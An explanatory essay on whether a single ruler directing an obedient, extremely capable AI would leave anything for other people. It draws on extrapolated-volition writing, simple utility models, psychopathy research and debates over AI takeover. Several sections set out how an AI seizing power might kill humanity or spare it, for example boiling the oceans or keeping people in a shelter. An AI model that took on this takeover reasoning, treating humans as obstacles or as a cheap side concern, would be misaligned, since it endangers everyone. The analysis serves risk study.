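# Would one person's idealized values leave anything for everyone else?

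## What would it mean for one person's idealized values to decide the future?

A person's idealized values are what that person would want if they knew more, thought better and had time to reflect. Writers on AI also call this the person's extrapolated volition. The idea comes up in discussions of AI because a company or government might one day build a system so capable that whoever directs it can overrule everyone else. If one person directs it, the future depends on what that person wants, and perhaps on what they would later come to want. Some writers expect that most people, including dictators, would leave the world in decent shape, while others expect that many would not.

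The discussion assumes an obedient AI, meaning one that does what its controller intends and does not act on values of its own. This is a large assumption, because nobody knows yet how to guarantee such obedience in a very capable system. A sole ruler is a single person whose wishes such an AI carries out and whom nobody can remove. No dictator so far has quite fitted that description, because dictators need soldiers who will shoot, officials who will collect taxes and workers who produce something to tax, and any of these people can stop cooperating, at some risk.

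The question has become topical partly because the race to build AI has turned into an argument about who should control it. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Oliver Habryka (2026), who runs the online forum LessWrong, says he often hears that America must build advanced AI before China does, because a Chinese system might serve Xi Jinping's values. (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition.) He also notes that current systems such as Claude and ChatGPT accept human correction, and he sees a fair chance that they would therefore leave decisions about the future to a person. It would then matter a great deal which person. One commenter on the post worried that even dictators now need most of their people fed and working, and that an AI that does all the work would remove that reason to look after anybody.

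### Wishes and volitions

The idea of an AI acting on a person's extrapolated wishes goes back to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky distinguished a person's decision from their volition. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B, so giving him box A doesn't really help him.

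Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on a wiki that explains ideas in AI alignment, gives a more everyday version. A friend asks for orange juice. The person fetching it finds none in the refrigerator but sees lemonade, and brings that, guessing that the friend would have asked for it if they had seen what was there. In another variant, the refrigerator does have orange juice, but it is poisonous. Hardly anyone thinks that bringing it would count as doing what the friend wanted.

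Besides gaining knowledge, a mind can change in two other ways that Arbital lists. It can consider more arguments, and it can understand itself better, perhaps gaining self-control as a result. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what feuds do to a society. In a harder case from Yudkowsky, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve. Fred says he is protecting other people, but in fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

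The further a person's values are extrapolated, the less recognizable the result may be to them. Yudkowsky calls this "distance." At short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the result. At medium distance, they would first need long education and argument. At long distance, their present self would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Two of Yudkowsky's other terms also matter for a single ruler. "Spread" means that extrapolation gives no single answer, because the person could develop in several ways. "Muddle" means that the person's wishes contradict each other, so they would complain whatever happened.

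Nobody has a procedure for working any of this out. Yudkowsky's description of how an AI would get from a brain to a volition is just "something complicated". A commenter under Habryka's post asked how, without a definite procedure, anyone can say what Putin's idealized values would be, or that he would not go mad along the way. Habryka replied that the concept is a good enough pointer for discussions like theirs, though he would welcome more work on it. I think the commenter has the stronger argument at long distances, where any forecast about a named person is a guess about the output of an unspecified process. At short distances, people make such predictions about each other every day, as with the lemonade.

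### Why "coherent", and how the term came to cover one person

Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating the volition of everybody alive and having the AI act where the results agree. "Coherent" mainly refers to that agreement. He defines this volition as what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". He states that the target is the volition of a population, not of any individual, and an early response, *SIAI CV critique*, accordingly uses the term "collective volition". Coherence depends on how strong and settled wishes are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, settled wish held by 10 percent of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent.

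Yudkowsky wanted to include everyone because he thought the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else, and because a plan that favoured its builders would give other people a motive to fight over it. He imagines a man named Dennis who sincerely thinks it fair that he should own the world, which is in effect the position a sole ruler would hold. Yudkowsky's answer is to take advice from anyone, but to delete the adviser's own name from it first. Hardly anyone would then have a reason to recommend Dennis.

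From early on, "coherent" had a secondary sense that applied to a single person. LessWrong's wiki page, also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, quotes Yudkowsky explaining that an AI working from one extrapolated human should act only on the coherent parts, and should keep options open where that person's extrapolation could have several different outcomes. The same page notes that people often use CEV for what an idealized version of one person would want, and it lists a 2012 post with "Personal CEV" in its title. One commenter under Habryka's post objected that one person has an extrapolated volition, and that "coherent" belongs to the step where many are combined.

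Extrapolating only one person's volition removes the step of looking for agreement among people, which provided much of the protection for everyone else. In Yudkowsky's scheme, it takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so people can more easily block a wish to hurt them. Arbital gives the example of hurting animals, which a small group that strongly objected should be able to stop because most of humanity would gain little from it. When only the ruler's volition counts, the only opposition comes from the ruler's own conscience. Yudkowsky also warned against extrapolating the person someone would become by making their decisions alone in a padded cell, and a ruler whom nobody can contradict is uncomfortably close to that situation.

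### The 2026 exchange

Habryka's post, dated 18 April 2026, argues that even Vladimir Putin's idealized values would probably turn out fairly well, especially compared with an empty universe or one that follows inhuman values. He thinks much of what looks like evil in leaders comes from the demands of keeping power, such as buying off cronies and crushing rivals, and that a ruler with nothing left to fear could stop. He argues that such people have friends and people they love, and that even a tiny concern about suffering could do a lot of good when resources are vast. He grants that some rulers might torture their existing enemies, but doesn't expect them to create trillions of new victims. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply dated 6 May, rejects the premise that people who would stay cruel are rare, and guesses, very roughly, that between 5 and 50 percent of people value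 the suffering of others for its own sake. The reply adds that such people probably reach power more often than others do. It also describes people who would ruin the future without malice, such as someone who makes everyone mortal because he believes that death gives life its meaning. Finally, it argues that the order of events could matter, because a tyrant who gained the power to edit his own mind before learning the facts might fix in place hatreds that he might have dropped if he had learned the facts first.

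### What a ruler wants, would want, and orders

Both sides are arguing about what a ruler would want after reflection. That is different from what the ruler wants today, and different again from what the ruler would tell the AI to do.

Suppose a ruler blames a minority for a famine that his own farm policy caused, and wants to drive them out. If he understood the cause and thought it over, he would be ashamed and leave them alone, so that is his idealized wish. But what happens to the minority depends on his orders. If he orders their expulsion on his first morning in power, before asking the AI what caused the famine, an obedient AI will drive them out, though it might warn him first. Yudkowsky considered a genie like this, which would explain to a man why his wish was dangerous, then grant it anyway once he told it to stop arguing. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between murder by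 such a genie and murder by bullet.

The optimistic argument is about a ruler's idealized values, and several commenters on Habryka's post doubted that those values would ever take effect. One wrote that the default result of Putin holding all the power is not Putin's extrapolated volition but something "much dumber". The same discussion included the objections that people dislike changing their minds and that a ruler might not listen to an AI that contradicted his convictions or implied that he was a bad person. Habryka partly agreed. He assumes a ruler with a powerful and substantially aligned AI, who therefore avoids plain mistakes, and he says that most of the worlds in which Putin ends up in power would be dumber than that. But he finds it hard to believe that such a ruler would stay the same, because Putin understands the use of intelligence and information, probably does not want to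 die, and would have centuries or millennia in which to change, so that staying the same would take deliberate effort.

Another commenter replied that a ruler could become far better informed without examining his values, and might even lock in the ones he has. Even if he did examine them, he might not become kinder. And a ruler who regrets an early massacre after a thousand years of reflection may not be able to undo it. So Habryka's appeal to a long horizon is more reassuring about the distant future than about the people alive when the ruler takes over.

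The gap can also benefit other people. A ruler with ordinary tastes might enjoy his palaces and leave everyone else alone, but if he reflected at length, he might arrive at the doctrine about death and impose it on them.

### Four levels of share

How much is left for everyone else depends on what counts as a share, and people in this debate often mean different things by it. The least demanding level is survival, which means the ruler does not kill people or let them die for lack of things he could easily spare. The next is a good life, with health, comfort, company and safety. The third is resources that people control themselves, such as land, energy or computing power, which they can use without the ruler's permission for purposes he does not share. The most demanding is a say over the future, meaning real influence on decisions that affect everybody, such as what happens to other planets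 or what kinds of new minds come into existence.

A ruler could easily grant everyone survival and a good life but deny them property, self-government and a say in the future. Suppose everyone on Earth has a house, excellent food and medicine that stops ageing, and the AI keeps them from harm, but the ruler owns all of it. His machines are turning other solar systems into monuments to his mother. A group that wants to found a town under its own rules cannot get the land, and someone who thinks the monuments are a waste has nobody to petition. Yudkowsky considers a similar future lost, the one in the story *With Folded Hands*, where robots protect people from death and distress without regard for their liberty.

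A commenter on the Arbital page suggests that enormous growth might settle most conflicts if people only wanted happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the world beyond their own lives, and those wishes compete for resources. More wealth in the ruler's hands therefore makes a good life for everyone easier to provide without giving anyone else a say.

If the AI obeys every order a sole ruler gives, he can later take back any resources he gives away, so what people hold is closer to a loan. To make the gift permanent, he would have to order the AI to refuse his own later orders to reclaim it. He would then have given up some of his power for good, which is much more to ask of a person than giving away resources he will never miss.

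Habryka's claim does not fit neatly into any of these levels. He expects that most people, given the power to decide the future, would fill it with flourishing beings, but he allows that these may be copies of the ruler, the ruler's children, or strange new minds. People now alive could therefore get nothing even if he is right. A ruler who provided for living people might still not provide for all of them. The commenter who raised the economic worry expected Putin to care slightly about ethnic Russians, and thought this would be enough to make them fantastically rich, but would not say the same of every world leader.

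## Could a very small amount of kindness be enough?

Optimists about a sole ruler argue that even slight goodwill on his part would be enough for everyone else to do well. The solar system holds far more energy and material than everyone alive could use, so looking after them all would take a tiny fraction of what he owned. It would also take hardly any of his time, because an obedient AI would do the work. One commenter on LessWrong imagined a ruler who tells the AI to make the world better for people, asks how it would do that, and picks from the options. And since nobody could remove him, he would have no reason to keep people poor or frightened for his own safety. On this view, he only has to want other people to do well a little more than he wants them to suffer, which the commenter described as lowering the bar to "just above zero".

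The commenter would not trust the head of one AI company with lunch money, yet guessed that the same man would probably produce a very good future as emperor for eternity. These judgments are compatible because people mostly cheat each other to get things they want and do not have, and a man who owned the Sun would have no need to cheat anyone for money. The commenter was still uneasy, since a sadist with the same power could cause permanent suffering, which might be worse than death.

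The abundance argument requires a person's empathy-sadism balance to be above zero. This balance is the strength of their wish for others to do well minus the strength of their wish for others to suffer. Someone who feels both strongly, such as a man who weeps at strangers' funerals and enjoys humiliating waiters, can have the same slightly positive balance as a recluse who barely thinks about anyone. The argument would work for either of them. How many people fall below zero is an empirical question.

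Measuring each person's kindness with one number is too simple, though, because people feel differently about different people. A ruler might be mildly well-disposed towards eight billion strangers and hate forty journalists. His average is positive, but that doesn't help the journalists. With enough resources, he could house and feed the strangers and also torment the journalists. So the argument gives people a reason to expect something from him only if he feels more goodwill than ill will towards them.

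### What a billionth of the Sun would buy

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and a billionth of that is 3.8 × 10^17 watts. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, counting all fuels as well as electricity, so a billionth of the Sun's output is about 19,000 times present world energy use. That is about 47 megawatts for each of 8.2 billion people, while the average person today accounts for about 2.4 kilowatts.

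People could not use all of this energy on Earth. It is more than twice the sunlight that reaches the planet, and nearly all of it would end up as heat if used here, making the surface too hot to live on. Most of it would have to go to machines or settlements elsewhere in space.

Survival takes far less. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would sustain everyone. That is about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output. Crops capture only around one percent of the sunlight that falls on them, so feeding people from fields would take perhaps a hundred times as much, still less than a trillionth. A trillionth would give each person 47 kilowatts, about 19 times what they use now. With a quadrillionth, each person would get 47 watts and starve. A ruler's generosity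 could therefore be too small to keep people alive, but only if it were very small.

If he leaves people where they are, he gives up more energy than they use. Suppose he wants to surround the Sun with collectors that catch all its light, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. He has to leave a gap so that sunlight can still reach Earth. By Yudkowsky's figure, Earth takes up about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the sky as seen from the Sun, so the gap would let through a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light.

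Delay may be a greater loss than the gap. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers an AI that would wreck the human habitat by expanding its industry as fast as it can. Keeping people alive would probably slow it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The notes estimate the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Keeping Earth intact would mean a larger loss, so an AI with only a trace of concern for humans might keep them in a shelter while it boils the oceans.

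A ruler could easily provide much more than a shelter. With a billionth of the Sun's energy, he could give everyone a good life and some of that energy to use as they liked, though they would still have no say over the future.

### How much a slightly kind ruler would give

A ruler may not help other people even if doing so would take only a small share of his resources. Suppose his total resources are 1, and he gives a share *s* to others and keeps 1 − *s*. The weight he puts on others is *a*, so if *a* is 0.5, a unit of energy spent on them pleases him half as much as a unit spent on himself. How much he gives depends on both *a* and how his own wants change as he gets richer.

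Take the ruler who turns solar systems into monuments to his mother, and suppose that each new monument pleases him as much as the last. His wants are linear, and his satisfaction is

U = (1 − s) + a·s = 1 − (1 − a)·s.

As long as *a* is below 1, every increase in *s* makes this number smaller, so he does best by giving nothing. This holds whether *a* is a billionth or 0.99. A commenter on LessWrong compared it to buying fruit. If peaches are worth $5 to you and apples are worth five cents, you buy peaches every time, not apples one percent of the time. Getting richer doesn't make the ruler more generous, because doubling his resources doubles both what he could do for others and the monuments he could build.

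Now suppose that each doubling pleases him equally, so that going from one palace to two is as good as going from a thousand to two thousand. His wants are logarithmic. With weights that add up to one, his satisfaction is

U = (1 − a)·ln(1 − s) + a·ln(s).

He should keep giving until a little more for others adds as much to the second term as it takes from the first. That happens when a/s = (1 − a)/(1 − s), which simplifies to s = a. A ruler who puts a billionth of his weight on others gives them a billionth of what he owns. If he owns the Sun, they get 47 megawatts each. If he owns a galaxy of a hundred billion similar stars, they get a hundred billion times as much, so in this case abundance makes a very small amount of kindness enough, as the optimists hope.

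The formula favors sharing, however, because ln(s) falls without limit as *s* approaches zero. Even a ruler with the faintest concern for others would find it infinitely bad to leave them with nothing, and few people feel that way about strangers. If we replace ln(s) with ln(s + e), where *e* is a tiny positive number, leaving others with nothing is only finitely bad, and the ruler gives them something only if *a* is larger than roughly *e*.

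A ruler can also have enough. Say that a millionth of his resources buys every palace, pleasure and year of life he will ever want. He has no use for the rest, so any positive weight on others, however small, is a reason to give it to them. The result hardly changes if he gets ever closer to being satisfied without quite getting there. One way to write this is

U = 1 − exp(−(1 − s)/k) + a·s,

with *k* at a millionth. If *a* is a billionth, he keeps about 35 millionths of everything and gives away the remainder.

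| The ruler's selfish wants | Others' share if *a* is a billionth | Others' share if *a* is a half |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Nothing | Nothing |
| Logarithmic | One billionth | One half |
| Saturating, with *k* at a millionth | About 99.997 percent | About 99.999 percent |

Other people's share rises from nothing to nearly everything down the middle column, even though the ruler's weight on them stays at a billionth. The shape of his wants therefore matters at least as much as the amount of his kindness. Modest tastes do not guarantee a favourable shape. A commenter under *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* imagined a very selfish dictator who keeps only a small bubble of activity around himself and stores most of the resources he can reach to prolong his own life. Such a man might live modestly and still have a use for all the resources available. Whether people's selfish wants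 level off is an open question.

The linear case is less bleak if the first bit of help, such as keeping people alive, counts for much more than the rest, as it surely would for most people. A reader of Redwood Research's notes sketched a mind that loses 1 point for every living person it kills, gains 1,000 points from using a star itself, and gains 10 points from letting humans use one. It would lose eight billion points by killing everyone, so it would give up the solar system to keep them alive. But it would never give up a second star, because it would lose 1,000 points to gain 10. Under a ruler with these values, people would survive, perhaps in comfort, but would never get anything more.

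Even this depends on how much the ruler gives up, in absolute terms, by sparing people. A month's delay loses a fixed fraction of everything he could ever reach, so the more there is to reach, the more he gives up. The commenter with the peaches noted that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy. To spare people, a linear ruler would have to prefer them to a galaxy of monuments. Someone replied that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy, which seems right about most people. The size of the universe doesn't support this claim about human decency, though.

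### A slightly cruel ruler

If *a* is negative and the ruler can only give or withhold, he gives nothing under all three formulas. But he can also spend resources on hurting people. Let *h* be the share he spends on this and *b* the strength of his wish to do it. The same formulas then apply, with *h* in place of *s* and *b* in place of *a*.

A monument builder with a slight taste for cruelty devotes nothing to it because he prefers monuments, though he may still hurt people when doing so takes no resources away from monuments. A ruler with logarithmic wants devotes a share equal to *b* to cruelty. If a ruler's selfish wants saturate and he has no other use for the surplus, even a faint wish for cruelty leads him to put nearly everything he owns into it. Saturating wants therefore make a slightly cruel ruler catastrophic for everyone else, even though they make a slightly kind one very good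 for them. Changing such a ruler's concern for others from a billionth above zero to a billionth below would change the use of almost every star he controls.

A desire to be cruel can also be fully satisfied at some point. Habryka doubts that a vengeful ruler would create new victims, which is plausible if the ruler holds a grudge, because a grudge has a limited number of targets. It is less plausible if he enjoys having people at his mercy in general, since he can always make more people. And if he leaves the rest of the universe empty, like the dictator in the bubble, no good elsewhere would offset what he does to the enemies he already has.

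Some of the dangerous wishes are not sadistic in the ordinary sense. One forum commenter observed that if tiny amounts of kindness receive a share of the resources, so do tiny amounts of other motives, such as a desire for justice. A ruler who thinks that thieves deserve to suffer may not want anyone else to suffer. But if he thinks a burglar deserves a thousand years of suffering, he now has the resources to inflict it.

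### The same dispute about AI

Writers on AI had already debated a similar question, in which an AI rather than a human ruler seizes power. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argued that an AI with no concern for humanity would kill everyone while pursuing other goals. It could use sunlight and the energy stored in living things, and it would have a further reason to get rid of humans because they might build a rival AI. Soares agreed that an AI that liked having people around would spare them. Similarly, horses lost most of their economic use when cars arrived, and those that remain are here because some people enjoy them. But he thought that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it became more capable, was almost as hard as solving alignment entirely.

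Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered Soares in the comments. He guessed that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. With so little at stake, even a very weak preference for humans to live, or for them to die, would decide the matter. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on preserving the environment, and he thought they would also spend more on helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would lack every such concern. He still put the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover at around 50 percent, mostly because of fighting during the takeover or between AIs.

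Yudkowsky's best-known contribution is a comparison with Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, whose fortune he gives as $170 billion. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of that fortune. Yudkowsky writes that if you ask Arnault for $77, he says no. Many readers took this to mean that the rich are never generous, but Yudkowsky explained in an addendum that his point was much narrower. He was answering people who thought the sheer size of the solar system would protect humanity from an AI that did not care about people. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Spending at random would not help either, because he would run out of money before buying three billion things at that price, and there are far more things than that he might buy.

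Christiano could accept all of that, because Yudkowsky was describing an AI with no concern for humans, and Christiano was arguing that there would be some. Redwood Research's notes support Christiano's side with rough numbers. They give about an 85 percent chance that an AI that has taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about an 80 percent chance that a small motive would be enough. Together, these give a roughly 70 percent chance that such a motive would exist and protect people from the AI's industrial expansion. The notes also include many further deaths from the takeover itself, and give an overall guess that about half of all living people would die.

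In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that things would go well even if an AI spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish within its budget until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. Or it might preserve humans only after altering them to suit its other preferences. They treat these cases as a side issue, and in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they say it is overwhelmingly more likely that such an AI would kill everyone.

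### What carries over to a human ruler

Yudkowsky's narrow point applies fully to a person. If a ruler does not care about others at all, it makes no difference to them whether he owns one star or a billion. But his and Soares's main reason for pessimism is that an AI probably would not care, and this applies much less to humans, who do keep horses. The worry about misunderstanding is also weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people rarely imagine how caring could go wrong because they are used to dealing with other humans, who share an enormous number of their values. A human ruler would already know, for example, that a happy life includes some variety.

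He would probably also give up less by sparing people than an AI would. An AI might be content to boil the oceans, but he and his family and friends need air and a tolerable climate, at least at first. Preserving these for themselves would also benefit other people.

On the other hand, humans hold grudges. Redwood Research considers it fairly unlikely that an AI would want to kill people, and counts this as a small part of the danger. A person who has fought his way to power has specific enemies. So a human ruler is more likely than an AI to feel kindness, but also more likely to feel hatred.

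The notes also list ways in which a small motive can exist and still not save anyone, and several of them fit a person:

- Impatience makes delay expensive. If losing a month matters a great deal to the ruler, he no longer sees the cost of sparing people as a billionth. A man of seventy who wants to see his monuments finished may feel this strongly, although he might relax once the AI has cured ageing.
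- Very small priorities tend to get forgotten. People and organisations are bad at carrying out tiny, cheap wishes that have little to do with their main business. An obedient AI makes this easier, since the ruler only has to give the order once, but he does have to give it.
- A trace of kindness counts for little during a struggle. If killing a million people makes victory noticeably more likely, a ruler who cares about them only slightly will kill them.

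So the abundance argument applies only after the ruler has won. While he is still taking power, he has a great deal to lose and helping others would take a larger share of his resources, so the argument gives people who stand in his way no reason to expect kindness.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the possibility that human motives such as honesty and helpfulness depend on a balance of power, which would not exist between a superintelligence and humanity. It would not exist between a sole ruler and everyone else either. Almost everything people know about each other's kindness comes from situations in which the person being treated well or badly could retaliate, leave or complain to someone.

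### Kindness on the ruler's terms

Even a ruler with plenty of goodwill may be kind to people as he would like them to be, rather than as they are. Suppose he grew up on a farm and believes that cities make people miserable. He moves everyone into villages with good doctors and orchards, and forbids them to leave because he believes they would be worse off elsewhere. Both *a* and *s* are high in the model, because *s* measures what he spends on people and *a* measures how much he values the results as he judges them. But neither measures what the villagers would have chosen, and he might have let them stay in their flats if he had cared about them less.

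Soares raised this objection against Christiano in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* He suggested that people who decided to preserve nature might well make deep changes to it, such as ending the suffering of wild animals or adjusting things to their own taste. If an AI preserved humanity in the same spirit, the result would be a facsimile. Yudkowsky and Soares later gave the example of conservationists who, given the chance, might remove mosquitoes that kill children. Most people would approve of that change, but a ruler who removed religion from his subjects, or instilled it in them, might feel just as sure that he had rid them of something harmful.

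In their longer argument, Christiano answered that ordinary people do not behave like this when the creatures they are helping can talk. If you try to help someone and they hate it, you normally try something else. The kindness he had in mind all along was caring, at least a little, whether weaker beings get what they themselves want, which usually means leaving them some room to run their own lives. A decent neighbour behaves this way, but many parents, missionaries and governments have often gone on helping people who loudly objected.

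Asking people what they want is not a complete safeguard either. Soares worried that people whose wishes aren't very consistent might agree to each step of a change and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. The farm-loving ruler's AI could, without using force, make the villages a little more attractive and the cities a little less attractive each year, until after two generations everyone had moved to the villages by choice.

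A ruler who cares about people in general also has to decide which people to help. If his own wants are satisfied, he has nearly everything to give away, and he can create new people to receive it. One participant in the argument over AI kindness expected that, after enough reflection, he would see no reason to favour the beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over others who could exist instead. A ruler who agreed might find that new people, designed to be cheerful and to like orchards, produce more happiness per watt than existing people do. If he values happiness linearly and does not mind whose it is, he would then give everything to the new people and leave nothing for those already alive.

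## How many people care nothing for others, or want them to suffer?

Abundance helps everyone else only if the ruler's empathy-sadism balance is above zero, so it matters how many people are at or below zero. Nobody has measured this balance directly, but psychologists have measured two related traits. Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, shallow emotion and lack of remorse. Sadism is wanting others to suffer for its own sake. A callous ruler is dangerous to people who are in the way of something he wants, and he might ignore them once he had enough of it. A sadistic ruler would still want them to suffer, however much he had.

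### How psychologists measure psychopathy

The standard measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A trained rater interviews a person, reads their files and scores 20 items. Each item gets 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it partly applies and 2 if it clearly applies, so the total runs from 0 to 40. American researchers usually count a score of 30 or more as psychopathy, while European researchers use 25, according to *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*. Among the young violent offenders in *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, 15.2 percent scored at least 25, but only 4.2 percent scored at least 30.

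Hare developed the checklist in prisons, and much of it concerns how people live rather than what they feel. Four items cover emotion: lack of remorse, shallow feelings, lack of empathy, and refusal to accept responsibility. Four more cover charm, grandiosity, lying, and manipulation. Most of the others concern an impulsive, irresponsible life and a history of trouble, including whether the person has broken the terms of a conditional release.

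A thoroughly callous man who has always controlled his temper and never been in trouble with the law would get all 8 points for the emotional items but none for the five antisocial ones, so he would need full marks on everything else to reach 30. A reckless career criminal could in principle reach 30 with no points for the emotional items, because the other 16 add up to 32. The checklist is therefore worse at finding callous people who aren't criminals, such as a callous statesman.

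For surveys, researchers often use a shorter screening version with 12 items, scored out of 24. People who score 18 or more count as psychopathic, and those with 13 to 17 as "maybe psychopathic", in the wording of *The Factor Structure and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist‐Short Version*.

Questionnaires are even cheaper, because people rate themselves. With one common scale, researchers count students as psychopathic if they agree with at least eight of 16 callous or manipulative statements. With several others, they set the cutoff two standard deviations above the average. This second method largely fixes the answer in advance, because when scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of people score that far above the average. If everyone became much kinder and the researchers recalculated the average, about 2.3 percent would still qualify.

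Dishonest people may also lie when asked whether they are dishonest. *What is malevolence?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites evidence that people with malevolent traits tend to conceal them from others. It also cites several studies in which they had at least partial insight into their own traits, so an anonymous questionnaire is probably still somewhat useful.

### How common it is

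*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies covering 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. The overall estimate of psychopathy's prevalence was 4.5 percent, but estimates from individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 percent.

| Group | Estimated prevalence | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6 to 7.9% |
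| Hare's checklist or its screening version | 1.2% | 0 to 3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9 to 9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0 to 5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7 to 10.6% |
| Employees of particular organisations | 12.9% | 3.2 to 24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6 to 15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5 to 5.9% |

Seven of the 16 samples behind the 4.5 percent figure consisted of students, who scored much higher than other adults, so the figure doesn't describe the general public, though people often quote it as if it did. Hare's checklist gives lower figures than questionnaires, partly because it is stricter and partly because researchers used the two on different people. When Sanz-García and colleagues analysed the instrument and the type of sample together, only the type of sample remained statistically significant, though the instrument came close. The high figure for organisations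 comes from three studies, one of an Australian advertising agency, with 668 people in total, so it is weak evidence about whether callous people rise to the top.

A survey of ordinary households gives a better idea of the general population. *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009) used the screening version with 638 people aged 16 to 74 in England, Wales and Scotland. Only 0.6 percent scored 13 or more, which includes the "maybe" range. The confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 1.6 percent, and 0.6 percent of 638 is about four people, so a handful of different answers would have changed the result considerably. The survey left out prisoners, but fewer than one British adult in 500 is in prison, so even if a quarter of prisoners are psychopathic, including them would add at most about 0.05 percentage points.

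A newer Spanish estimate is similar. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) puts clinical psychopathy at around 0.55 percent and a milder form at around 1.65 percent. The researchers checked 682 adults' answers to a general personality questionnaire for combinations of traits matching six definitions of psychopathy. The figures are probably a little low, because psychology students recruited these adults from among their relatives and friends between 2002 and 2004, and would seldom have invited people whose relatives avoid them.

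Severe psychopathy probably affects about one adult in a hundred, or fewer, and looser definitions give several times as many. *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson, 2026) cites a British finding that people who scored high for psychopathy were 0.7 percent of the population but accounted for 17.5 percent of violent incidents over five years, 25 times their share. The comparison is slightly circular, since past violence raises a person's score. It also mostly concerns violent people who lack self-control, and they are unlikely to end up in charge of an AI company.

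### A type of person or a matter of degree?

All these percentages depend on a cut-off, which would be easier to choose if psychopaths were a distinct kind of person. Psychologists use taxometric methods to test whether scores come from two separate groups or from one continuous range.

To see how one such method works, suppose you have the height, voice pitch and beard length of a thousand adults, but don't know who is a man and who is a woman. You sort them by height and check how closely deep voices go with beards within each band. Nearly all the shortest people are women and nearly all the tallest are men, so there is little connection in those bands. The middle bands mix men and women, and the people with deep voices are mostly the people with beards, so the connection is strongest there. This peak is a sign of two groups, because you wouldn't expect it if there were only one. For psychopathy,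 researchers might sort people by how manipulative they are and check how closely callousness goes with a criminal history in each band.

*Psychopathy as a taxon* (Harris, Rice and Quinsey, 1994), an early study of offenders in a secure psychiatric hospital, found signs that psychopaths form a distinct class, mainly in items about childhood behaviour. Later work with better data found a continuum instead. Guay and colleagues (2007) found one in checklist scores from 4,865 male prisoners, and a study of young people cited by PsychopathyIs (2023), an information website about the condition, reached the same conclusion. Most researchers now accept that psychopathic traits vary by degree, as height does, and that the line between a psychopath and everyone else is a convention.

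This means the percentage of people who are psychopaths depends on where the cutoff is set, as does the percentage who are tall. For a sole ruler, the important difference is between caring slightly about others and not caring at all, and a cutoff of 30 points on Hare's checklist doesn't mark that difference. A man who scores 32 may adore his daughter, while one who cares about nobody may score only 12, partly because he has held the same job for thirty years.

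### What callous people lack

Callous people might be unable to feel for others, or they might be able to but not bother. Harma Meffert and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (2013). They scanned the brains of 18 male offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men while the men watched short films of one hand stroking, hitting or pushing away another. The researchers also did similar things to the men's own hands, to see which parts of the brain became active when they felt the touch themselves.

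When the men simply watched the films, those parts of the brain responded less in the offenders than in the comparison group. When the researchers then asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, the difference became much smaller.

This is some evidence that the offenders could respond to other people's feelings but usually didn't. That supports the optimists, because a ruler who already had this ability wouldn't have to acquire it. But the gap only narrowed, and 18 men is a small group. A torturer who enjoys his work also presumably has a fairly good idea of what his victim feels, so someone's brain could respond to another person's pain much as it does to his own without his wanting that pain to stop.

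The offenders tried to empathize because a researcher asked them to, for a few minutes, when it required no sacrifice. A ruler whom nobody can remove would have to decide for himself to pay attention to people he finds boring, or to have his AI remind him. The experiment doesn't show whether he would want to, and callous people seem to have little inclination to do so.

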